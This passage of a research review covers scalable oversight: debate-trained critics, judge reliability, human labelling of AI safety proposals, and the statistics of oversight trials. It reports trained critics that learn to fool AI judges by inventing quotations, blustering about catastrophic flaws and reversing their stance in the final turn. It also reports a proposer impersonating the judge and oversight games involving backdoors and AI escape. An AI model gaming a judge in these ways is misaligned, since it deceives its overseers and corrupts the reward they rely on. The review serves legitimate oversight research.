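The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted points for any excess. Bob could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The team didn't report results for any limit above 150 words, so 150 is the longest limit known to work, and this is known only for this judge.

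The team accepts that its 150-word limit may suppress useful critiques, since some subtle errors take longer to explain. The limit also didn't make Bob honest. In most runs his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended only on the judge rejecting them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He wrote in capitals and claimed to have found catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some of this because users would see only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob's intended role to that of a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts.

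The team also tried a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to give its assessment in fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. Replies gave no advantage with the standard judge.

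Another experiment suggests that the judge limits what a critic can learn. The team froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well, but improved slowly when the task was to convince the judge of the truth. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

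Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result from a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They also trained one model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, and ended between that of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers.

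Meanwhile, in the longer version of the debate, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often agreed with the proposer in its first turn and then called the solution incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge also got worse, but more slowly.

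The proposer could improve while the judge deteriorated because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and only 5% of wrong ones. It would reject most good work, but right solutions would still score above the average more often than wrong ones, so the proposer would still learn to produce them. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, all eight attempts would score the same and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

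Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute the different outcomes mainly to the task. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve nearly all the problems, and their stronger judge could already assess them. Kenton's team thinks this led Wells's team to handicap its model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, which still had room to improve at both solving and criticising.

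That may be part of the answer, but Google DeepMind's own pilot runs suggest that the rules also contributed. Without a word limit, its critic also learned to win regardless of the truth on the harder problems and with the better models. Wells and colleagues blame the rules too, because their critic always gained from a rejection and always had the last word. They expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks, but they ran each condition only once and put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Repeating their experiment with short critiques would help separate the two explanations.

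The teams also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside Alice gave results similar to the baseline or worse. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) found the opposite, using a substitute for training that takes less compute. The researchers sampled many answers and favoured those the judge scored highest. On coding problems, selecting answers this way without a critic made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic without selecting among its critiques removed the problem, and also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference.

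Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the main tests covered only 28 questions and that this kind of selection, unlike training, can't discover a trick that works across questions. Whether the critic trains matters in practice, because a critic that doesn't train can't learn new ways to fool the judge.

### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues looked at whether adding a critic to open consultancy makes the judge's verdicts accurate enough to be worth training on. They didn't train any models.

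They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying right answers and another for identifying wrong ones. With 61% of the answers right, a judge that accepted them all would be 61% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict, to see whether it had checked anything itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with a critic |
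|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The team concludes that a critic must have this advantage and that the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the same three pairings, which were also the most capable, so five pairings can't show which factor matters most. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair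 fell to 7.3 points.

The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong answers, which matters most for a training reward. One problem asked for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed program ruled out only values of s below n, and without a critic the judge accepted it. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so with three nodes the sum can't be below 5. The judge worked this out itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

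*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a debate between gpt-oss models in which the critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that listed a special case for n = 0, though the code had none, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Even a judge that appears to check may be following the critic. In a June 2026 update, the team compared judges' recall, the share of relevant cases a judge identifies, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of this gap is probably because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. Still, the team suspects that its judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though this judge had almost always seemed to check in the transcripts with correct verdicts.

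The update also added mathematics and reported gains on five of eight combinations of models and task. One of the new gains, on mathematics with the gpt-oss judge, looks doubtful. The judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 when the proposer defended its answer unopposed, but 0.750 when it read the answer without any argument. Debate avoided the harm done by one-sided argument but did not improve on showing the judge the answer alone.

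Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that gained, judges who read only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94–99% of the time. A single critique can therefore label answers of this kind with less computation. These debates were too short to test narrowing a dispute over many rounds, as the theory proposes. Rebuttals may also be more useful in training, as they were for Google DeepMind's weakened judge.

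One commenter on the post objected that a critic allowed to agree isn't an opponent, and that the method is an elaborate form of grading. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate isn't adversarial and plan to train models under both adversarial and non-adversarial rules. So far, their results apply only to critics with no reason to mislead.

### What is unknown because no person judged

Apart from the trial by Wen and colleagues, every verdict in these experiments came from an AI model. Kenton and colleagues chose an AI judge because one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, and people can't assess such attempts fast enough. In their plan, people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. Both jobs depend on knowing how people respond to critiques, which none of the debate training runs measured.

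It isn't known whether people would check a trained critic's claims or take them on trust. A person who reads that a program fails when n = 0 can run it to check, but a rater in the honesty project who reads that a test measures politeness may have no quick way to find out. Verdicts alone wouldn't show whether people had checked. The gpt-oss judge checked far less once a critic was present, yet its macro-F1 hardly changed. It also isn't known how people would react to Bob's capitals and talk of catastrophic flaws. The bluster might put them off, or it might alarm them and lead them to reject sound work, as it led the AI judge to do in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

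The 150-word limit may not suit people either. It counters one AI judge's bias toward long texts, and people may have different weaknesses. They tire and skim, which is a reason to keep arguments short, but a layperson may also need definitions that a model trained on mathematics doesn't. Human debaters in the 2023 story trial had 750 characters per turn, roughly 125 words, but they could settle most questions with a quotation. An unfamiliar statistical error could take longer to explain.

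Finally, human labels may go out of date as the model changes. Elasky and colleagues note that labels collected before training increasingly describe answers the model no longer gives. In Google DeepMind's baseline, labels gathered at the start would have contained few examples of Alice impersonating the judge, but a third of the way through training, Alice did so in nearly every solution.

The same problem affects the labels developers use to test or adjust an AI judge. Wells and colleagues assume developers will fine-tune the judge to agree with people on a small set of debates. If those debates come from an untrained critic, they can't show whether people and the judge would agree about a critic that has learned to turn against the proposer in its last turn.

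It is also unknown how often people would need to label new answers, because no one has measured how quickly a model trained with debate moves beyond the answers that people have labelled. In Wang's experiments, models typically took 13 to 49 training steps to get their judge to accept 30% of the wrong answers that it would originally have rejected. Each step used 64 answers, so this took about 800 to 3,200 answers. However, those experiments used tiny models, a fixed AI judge and no critic.

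## Long research tasks on which experts disagree

In most trials so far, people judged each answer within an hour, and the experimenters knew which answers were right. A research project may take weeks, and specialists may still disagree about its results. AI safety research is a useful case because some laboratories hope to hand much of it to AI agents and will then have to decide whether to trust the agents' reports.

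Bowkis and colleagues describe a scenario in which developers use one generation of agents to study whether the next is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy that agent, and it helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that no agent is deliberately sabotaging the research, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

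Human researchers have made this kind of mistake too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, although they had little evidence for it. Experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led them to abandon it. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake through further testing, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an agent is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

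Most oversight protocols split the work into parts, but this doesn't remove the need for judgement. For example, if an experiment used a model that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly, someone has to decide how much the result reveals about a model that wasn't trained that way, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols assume one person can judge each part correctly. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true of safety research is, in their view, an open question.

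### Ten judgements that are each 95% reliable

Suppose the report on the honesty project depends on ten such judgements, and each is right 95% of the time. If the conclusion needs all ten and their errors are independent, the chance that it is sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so four reports in ten contain at least one bad judgement.

Now suppose that all ten judgements rely on the same measure of honesty, which is faulty in 4% of projects. When it is faulty, all ten are wrong. Otherwise, each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. Each judgement is still right about 95% of the time, but the chance that all ten are right rises to 0.96 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 87%.

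Correlation therefore helps when a conclusion depends on all ten judgements being right, but hurts when the judgements are separate pieces of evidence and the conclusion holds as long as most of them are right.

| How errors arise | All ten right | At least half wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 0.006% |
| Mostly from one shared measure | 87% | 4% |
| Always together | 95% | 5% |

A developer who treated the ten as independent when they shared a measure would underestimate the risk in the last column by a factor of more than 600.

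Shared errors can also be harder to notice. When errors are independent, nearly four in five of the flawed reports contain exactly one bad judgement. A second reviewer will probably disagree with it, and it may conflict with the other nine. If the measure is faulty, the ten judgements support one another, and a second reviewer who trusts the measure will agree with them all. A reviewer who doubts the measure could expose the problem by examining any of the ten, so one sceptic may be more useful than several extra reviewers who share the assumption.

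Bowkis and colleagues expect such links to be common in automated research. The agents share weights and training data, their reviewers share biases, and the papers share methods and assumptions. Some links are easy to find, such as a technique that two papers both use, but a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them seem related. Developers could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave less evidence to combine, but they would have to trust its choice.

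Engineers outside AI safety face the same problem. When they write safety cases, they sometimes draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on which, though a network can include only the links somebody has thought of. Prover-estimator debate offers another partial answer, because its stability condition allows for any pattern of linked errors. In the example, however the errors are related, at least half the judgements can be wrong in at most 10% of projects. That figure is safe to use when nobody knows the links, but it is so cautious that many sound conclusions would fail a strict safety threshold.

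### How researchers labelled safety proposals

To test a protocol on research, experimenters need to know which judgements are correct. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to establish this in *TASTE* for one small part of research, choosing between proposals. Their benchmark measures how often AI models prefer the same proposals as experienced safety researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was what research could help people anticipate attacks they hadn't designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each proposal, four of them gave scores alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

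Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Talking to a partner didn't bring people closer to researchers outside the pair: across all the revised scores, agreement with the other pair was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, at 68%. When researchers were strongly confident before discussion, it was 59%, and with 65 to 76 comparisons in each group, the rise could be chance. Baig and colleagues credit discussion and confidence together for the improvement from 53% to 68%, but filtering by confidence seems to have contributed more.

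The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. These limits left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and that researcher's preference counts as the right answer for each pair.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team estimated how well people would do using scores that could come from different researchers. For each proposal, it drew a score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then counted the proposal with the higher score as the human choice. Leaving out ties, this choice matched the label 77% of the time over 85 pairs. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The team thinks 77% is slightly too low because people use a five-point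 scale differently.

### Why the best model scored 60%

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time when it could reason at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. Almost all the others scored within the range that guessing would produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

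Some of the shortfall arose because the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions had asked both people and models not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When the team hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

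A reader objected in the comments on *TASTE* that the researchers had discussed their scores while the models hadn't. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. If it wasn't, the labels record first impressions, and a model that assessed the proposals more carefully than the researchers did might score lower as a result.

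Models do much better at research decisions when there is a score to aim for. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave people and models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Both chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, with an efficiency advantage equivalent to 2.3 times more computing power (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

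The two benchmarks differ in more than whether they have a score, so comparing them doesn't prove that models are bad at judging work that can't be measured. TASTE's labels might simply be noisy, but the researchers' 77% suggests that they contain something other people can recognise and most models can't yet.

### When the answer key is an opinion

Baig and colleagues treat human judgement as ground truth because they see no alternative for the tasks that are hardest to verify. They deal with disagreement by focusing on cases where people agree. This makes the benchmark more reliable but removes many of the close decisions that a developer would most want help with.

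Agreement is also different from accuracy. Suppose each pair of proposals does have a better one, and two researchers are each right with probability r, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

An agreement rate of 77% implies an accuracy r of about 87%. A perfect judge would score only about 87% against one researcher's labels, because about 13% of the labels would be wrong. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, as a panel of physicists in 1880 probably would have about the aether, even 87% may overstate their accuracy, and a model with the same belief could outscore the perfect judge.

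The standard for a correct answer depends on why people disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to classify the reasons for disagreement.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how well techniques work or how future AI will behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
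| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, gaps in knowledge and confusing texts. In these cases there is a correct answer that somebody has missed. Careful reading and a search of earlier work could resolve the misreadings and gaps in knowledge.

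Disagreements about whether a technique will work also have an answer, but people may have to do the research to find it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting around this in oversight experiments by using finished projects whose results are known to the experimenters but appeared after the model's training data ends. The human judges would also have to be unfamiliar with the results.

No result would settle how to weigh novelty against feasibility. A laboratory can decide whose priorities to follow and measure how well a judge applies them, but calling a judge with other priorities inaccurate would be misleading. If experimenters record only which proposal each researcher prefers, they can't tell whether researchers disagree because they have different priorities or because one of them misread a proposal. If a protocol then brings judges closer to the majority, the experimenters won't know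 whether it corrected mistakes or made people adopt someone else's priorities.

### Defects spread across many steps

People can also miss mistakes that everyone would recognise once they saw them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent was in use, but the team generated the conversations for the study, each with five to nine customer messages. In one, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then says to confirm the order anyway. A judge who reads only the agent's last reply can't tell whether it was safe, because that depends on what was already in the cart.

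An automatic check passed or failed each conversation, and an AI judge scored it separately. A person reading one batch of conversations found nine recurring problems, and the automatic system had caught two of them. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects and the check flagged none.

The main fault was in the system around the AI judge. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so the judge's scores had no effect on the result. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes stopped a conversation from passing. Of the notes, 114 concerned the cart or order confirmation. The judge could score only three qualities (understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

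Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often saw the defects but had nowhere to report them. But they sorted the judge's notes by keyword and don't give the share that matched a defect people had confirmed, so some may have been false alarms. The study still shows that counting only final verdicts can be misleading. A rater in the honesty project might notice that the agent had discarded some runs, but have only a "clarity" box to mention it in.

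The human reviews were incomplete as well. Two people independently read 80 of the conversations without seeing the AI judge's opinion. They gave the same verdict on 72 of them, which looks like excellent agreement, but most conversations had no defect for anyone to find. One reviewer reported 15 defects and the other nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight cases where they disagreed, one reviewer had missed a real defect. A measure called Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

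κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

If the reviewers missed defects independently, their overlap suggests about 17 in total (15 × 9 / 8), so the pair would have found nearly all of them. If some defects are hard for anyone to see, both reviewers will have missed the same ones and the true number is higher. The overlap doesn't show which is the case. The count for the batch with 23 defects is uncertain in the same way, since it comes mainly from one person's reading.

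Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one company's agent and deliberately included many conversations with problems that depend on earlier messages. Ordinary customers would probably run into fewer of these problems. But a research task has far more steps than a coffee order. An agent might exclude some runs on the third day for a good reason, then write on the tenth that the report covers every run. Each step could look fine to someone who checks it separately.

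### Experts who each rule out one answer

When no single expert understands a whole task, several specialists may each be able to judge part of it. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask specialists only whether the answer lies in their own field. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure it isn't heart disease. The paper, presented at ICLR 2026, shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from these partial answers.

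Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the experimenters pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer in their field is correct. A yes identifies the correct answer, but most replies will be no, which rules out one wrong answer.

Suppose the AI system's true accuracy is A. When it is right, a specialist never rules out its answer. When it is wrong, the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so it matches the system's answer with probability 1/(K − 1). The share q of ruled-out answers that the system avoided should therefore be

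q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1)

which gives the estimate

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

For example, suppose specialists rule out the system's answer on 30 of 300 questions, each with four possible answers. Then q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. This is the same as counting each caught error as three, which gives an estimated 90 wrong answers out of 300.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many samples. A single sample can be well off, because a ruled-out answer carries less information than a correct one. To be as precise as n correct answers, the method needs

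(1 + (K − 2)/A) × n

ruled-out answers. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is almost four times as many. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is no further from the truth than

(K − 1) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where n is now the number of ruled-out answers. (They give a second limit too, which is sometimes tighter.) In the example with 300 questions, this guarantees with 95% probability that the error is at most 24 percentage points. The typical error is only about five points, but a developer who wanted a guarantee of five would need more than 6,600 questions.

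The team tested the method on exams with known answers, using small OpenAI models. The table shows averages over three runs, with the typical error of a single run in brackets.

| Examination | Accuracy on the full set of correct answers | Estimate from ruled-out answers only | Estimate from both kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, mixed subjects | 78.0% | 77.0% (±8.0) | 78.0% (±1.8) |
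| MedQA-USMLE, medical licensing | 92.7% | 92.7% (±2.7) | 91.9% (±1.1) |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 59.5% | 59.2% (±9.4) | 65.1% (±3.3) |

The accuracy estimates from ruled-out answers are close on average but vary widely between runs. Combining them with some correct answers makes the result much steadier. The combined GPQA figure is almost six points too high because the estimates from the sample of correct answers and the larger set of ruled-out answers were both too high.

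The researchers also used the partial answers to guide two programs that automatically design AI agents. On three tests, the resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones. This suggests that the signal is good enough to train on, at least when the partial answers are correct.

These labels were always correct, because the team generated them from the answer keys, without specialists. Real specialists would sometimes rule out the right answer, and the formula magnifies such mistakes. Suppose 2% of the ruled-out answers are right, and these mistakes are independent of the AI system's errors. A system with 70% accuracy would then appear about 66% accurate with four options and about 50% accurate with 16, and collecting more answers wouldn't correct this. Yin and colleagues mention versions of the method that allow for mistaken or uncertain labels, but they haven't combined them with this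 protocol. A trial with real specialists would show how often they are wrong when they say something is outside their field.

The method also needs a fixed list of answers that divides neatly between fields. Yin and colleagues suggest debugging as a possible use, since engineers responsible for different components can each say whether a fault lies in theirs. But no single engineer is responsible for a fault that arises only from how two components interact. In the honesty project, a programmer might rule out a coding error and a statistician a faulty calculation, but neither may feel responsible for asking whether the test measures honesty.

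### Trials with work that takes days

Few trials, if any, have run a complete oversight protocol with people on work that lasts for days. Human experts in Sherburn's study could work on a problem for up to 120 hours, but they were doing the research rather than overseeing it. Bowkis and colleagues list trials in which non-experts use AI help to oversee research tasks as work still to be done.

The amount of work required is an obvious reason. An experimenter needs about 300 judgements under each of two protocols to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 80%. If each judgement takes two days, that comes to 1,200 working days, or about five years of one person's time, not counting the work of the experts who establish the right answers.

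Short trials can't easily replace long ones, because some problems arise only over time. A judge who spends a week on a report may forget by Friday what seemed odd on Monday. They may also become reluctant to reject work they have already partly approved. But a week also gives them time to rerun an experiment, ask a colleague or learn the statistics they need, which they couldn't do in 20 minutes.

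## How to collect human data that tests and improves a protocol

Before paying anyone to judge weeks of work, researchers can learn a lot about a protocol from tasks that take minutes. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether debate helps raters find statistical mistakes in two-page research reports. Half the reports contain a mistake that the experimenters planted or that later work exposed, so the laboratory has ground truth.

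### Setting up a fair trial

Each rater first reads a report alone and estimates how likely it is to be sound. Without this estimate, the laboratory can't tell a corrected mistake from a right answer that the rater would have given anyway. The laboratory then assigns raters to protocols at random and runs all the groups at the same time. Rahman and colleagues ran their consultancies before their debates, and part of Google DeepMind's fact-checking study compared experienced raters with new ones. Both comparisons mixed the effect of the protocol with that of experience.

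The trial needs several baselines because each answers a different question.

| Compare debate with | What a better result for debate would show |
|---|---|
| Raters working alone for the same time | The AI systems' arguments help |
| Accepting every answer the AI system gives | The raters add something to the AI system |
| Raters who hear one AI system defend the answer it prefers | The opponent helps |
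| An AI judge reading the same debates | People judge these debates better than the AI judge |

Reports picked at random show how often raters are wrong on average. A debater in training would look for the cases raters get wrong, as in the argument with 1,000 steps, so the laboratory also needs reports chosen by an adversary. The adversary, either an AI system or a team of people, tries many reports and arguments on a pilot panel and keeps the ones that fooled the panel. A new panel then judges those.

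The fresh panel separates random slips from systematic errors. Suppose the pilot panel judges 1,000 reports once each and gets 50 wrong. If those were random slips, the fresh panel will misjudge only two or three of the 50. If they came from a shared misconception, it will misjudge most of them, and a dishonest debater could use that misconception to mislead the next panel.

Researchers could share such questions. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. It also asks for tests in which the judge doesn't see everything an agent did, and for a research-advice benchmark whose scores don't simply rise with computing power and training on checkable tasks. TASTE may be a start on such a benchmark, since several of the strongest general models did no better than chance on it.

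### How many judgements a trial needs

A trial has 80% power if it would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. For two separate groups of equal size, the number of independent judgements needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a more general version that also covers trials with AI predictions.

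Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 judgements per group. Detecting a rise from 41% to 57%, roughly what Carro and colleagues saw after debates, takes only about 150. Most human trials so far were too small to detect a five-point improvement, so a null result from one of them doesn't rule one out.

Asking the same people before and after a debate is cheaper, because each person serves as their own comparison. If d is the share of people whose answer changes between right and wrong and g is the net gain in accuracy, the number of people needed is

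n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

In the trial by Carro and colleagues, 25% of the debate group switched and the net gain was 16.3 points. About 66 people would be enough to detect that change. But some people might have changed their minds just from thinking about the question again. To rule that out, a study needs a second group that spends the same time on the question without a debate.

These formulas count independent judgements, and five people who read the same debate provide fewer than five. If the honest debater explained the key point badly, all five are more likely to be wrong. Kohli's formula for the effective votes of a panel gives the size of this reduction.

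Suppose the laboratory collects 1,470 judgements by showing each of 294 debates to five people, and the correlation between judgements of the same debate is 0.2. Each group of five then counts as about 2.8 independent judgements, so the 1,470 count as only about 817. Even with an unlimited number of readers, the 294 debates couldn't provide the equivalent of more than 1,470 independent judgements, so it is usually better to pay for more debates than for more readers of each. Treating repeated samples as independent makes a result look more precise than it is, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this.

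The library also corrects for the number of comparisons a team makes. A team that tests nine useless kinds of help at the 5% threshold has a 37% chance of finding at least one that seems to work, if the tests are independent. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem.

### Whether telling the truth pays

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a protocol. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are usually right on the questions in such tests, so this judge would be very accurate while providing no oversight.

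They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their agent score difference (ASD) is

ASD = log T − log F

T is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI system has argued for it. F is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that one instead. The two come from separate sessions, so they don't have to add up to 1. If T is 0.8 and F is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, and the system scores slightly higher when it argues for the true answer. Under OpenTrust, both are 1 and the ASD is zero, because the system scores the same whichever answer it argues for.

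Logarithms become infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability, so the team's experiment used a version based on the Brier score. It simplifies to 2 × (T − F), which makes the results easy to interpret. GPT-4o-mini judged 100 school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong answer.

| Protocol | Score | T − F |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
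| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

The score for the judge alone is what an AI system would earn by agreeing or disagreeing with the judge's opinion. Debate rewarded honesty most, but its lead over the judge alone was under ten points on easy problems. Consultancy did much worse than a single argument. The team suspects that letting the judge ask questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead it.

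Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues seem too harsh in arguing that earlier debate experiments used the wrong measure for consultancy. When AI systems argue for each answer equally often, T − F equals twice the judge's average probability for the truth, minus one, so trials that assigned sides at random measured almost the same thing as the ASD. The ASD adds most when the AI system chooses its own side, as in open consultancy, because experimenters must then also find out what would have happened if it had lied.

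The measure shows whether judges' mistakes would lead an AI system to be rewarded for lying. Before the debates in the trial by Carro and colleagues, 41% of people chose the true statement and 59% the false one, a difference of −17 points. An AI system rewarded for agreeing with them would have received more reward by lying. After the debates the difference was +15 points, so it would have received more reward by telling the truth.

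In a human trial, the honest and dishonest cases for each question would have to go to different people, because nobody can judge the same question afresh a second time. The result also depends on how well current models lie when told to. An average can hide a few questions on which lying is highly rewarded, so the team suggests looking at the worst cases too.

### Scaling curves without people

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseer and its opponent become more capable. AI models played both roles in four games. The overseer had to judge a debate, find the killer in the party game Mafia, spot a backdoor in a program, or stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario. The researchers rated each model in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, on which

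chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

On the main set of debate questions, more capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters. This is encouraging because it suggests that a good judge can withstand a strong debater. In the backdoor game, however, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

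The team used these curves to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee one that is 400 points more capable. The estimate allowed for intermediate steps, in which each model that passes oversight then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each give 64% overall. The best arrangement had an estimated success rate of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape scenario. Debate's rate is much higher mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

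No person played the overseer in any of the games, so the curves show how AI overseers compare with one another, but not where a human judge would fall or how far AI help would move that judge up. Chatbot Arena scores can't place a human judge on the curves because they rate chatbots. Experimenters could measure human performance by having people judge the same debates and inspect the same programs. The results might well differ between games, since Engels and colleagues note that their backdoors were often obvious to humans.

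### Correcting an AI judge with a human sample

A laboratory that can't afford enough human verdicts can have an AI judge assess everything and people check a sample. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science*, combines the two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study how well it works for AI judges. In words, the method is

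corrected pass rate = AI judge's pass rate − (AI judge's pass rate on the sample − human pass rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People and the AI judge then both check the same 500 additional outputs, chosen at random from the same source.

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge passes | 325 | 75 |
| AI judge fails | 15 | 85 |

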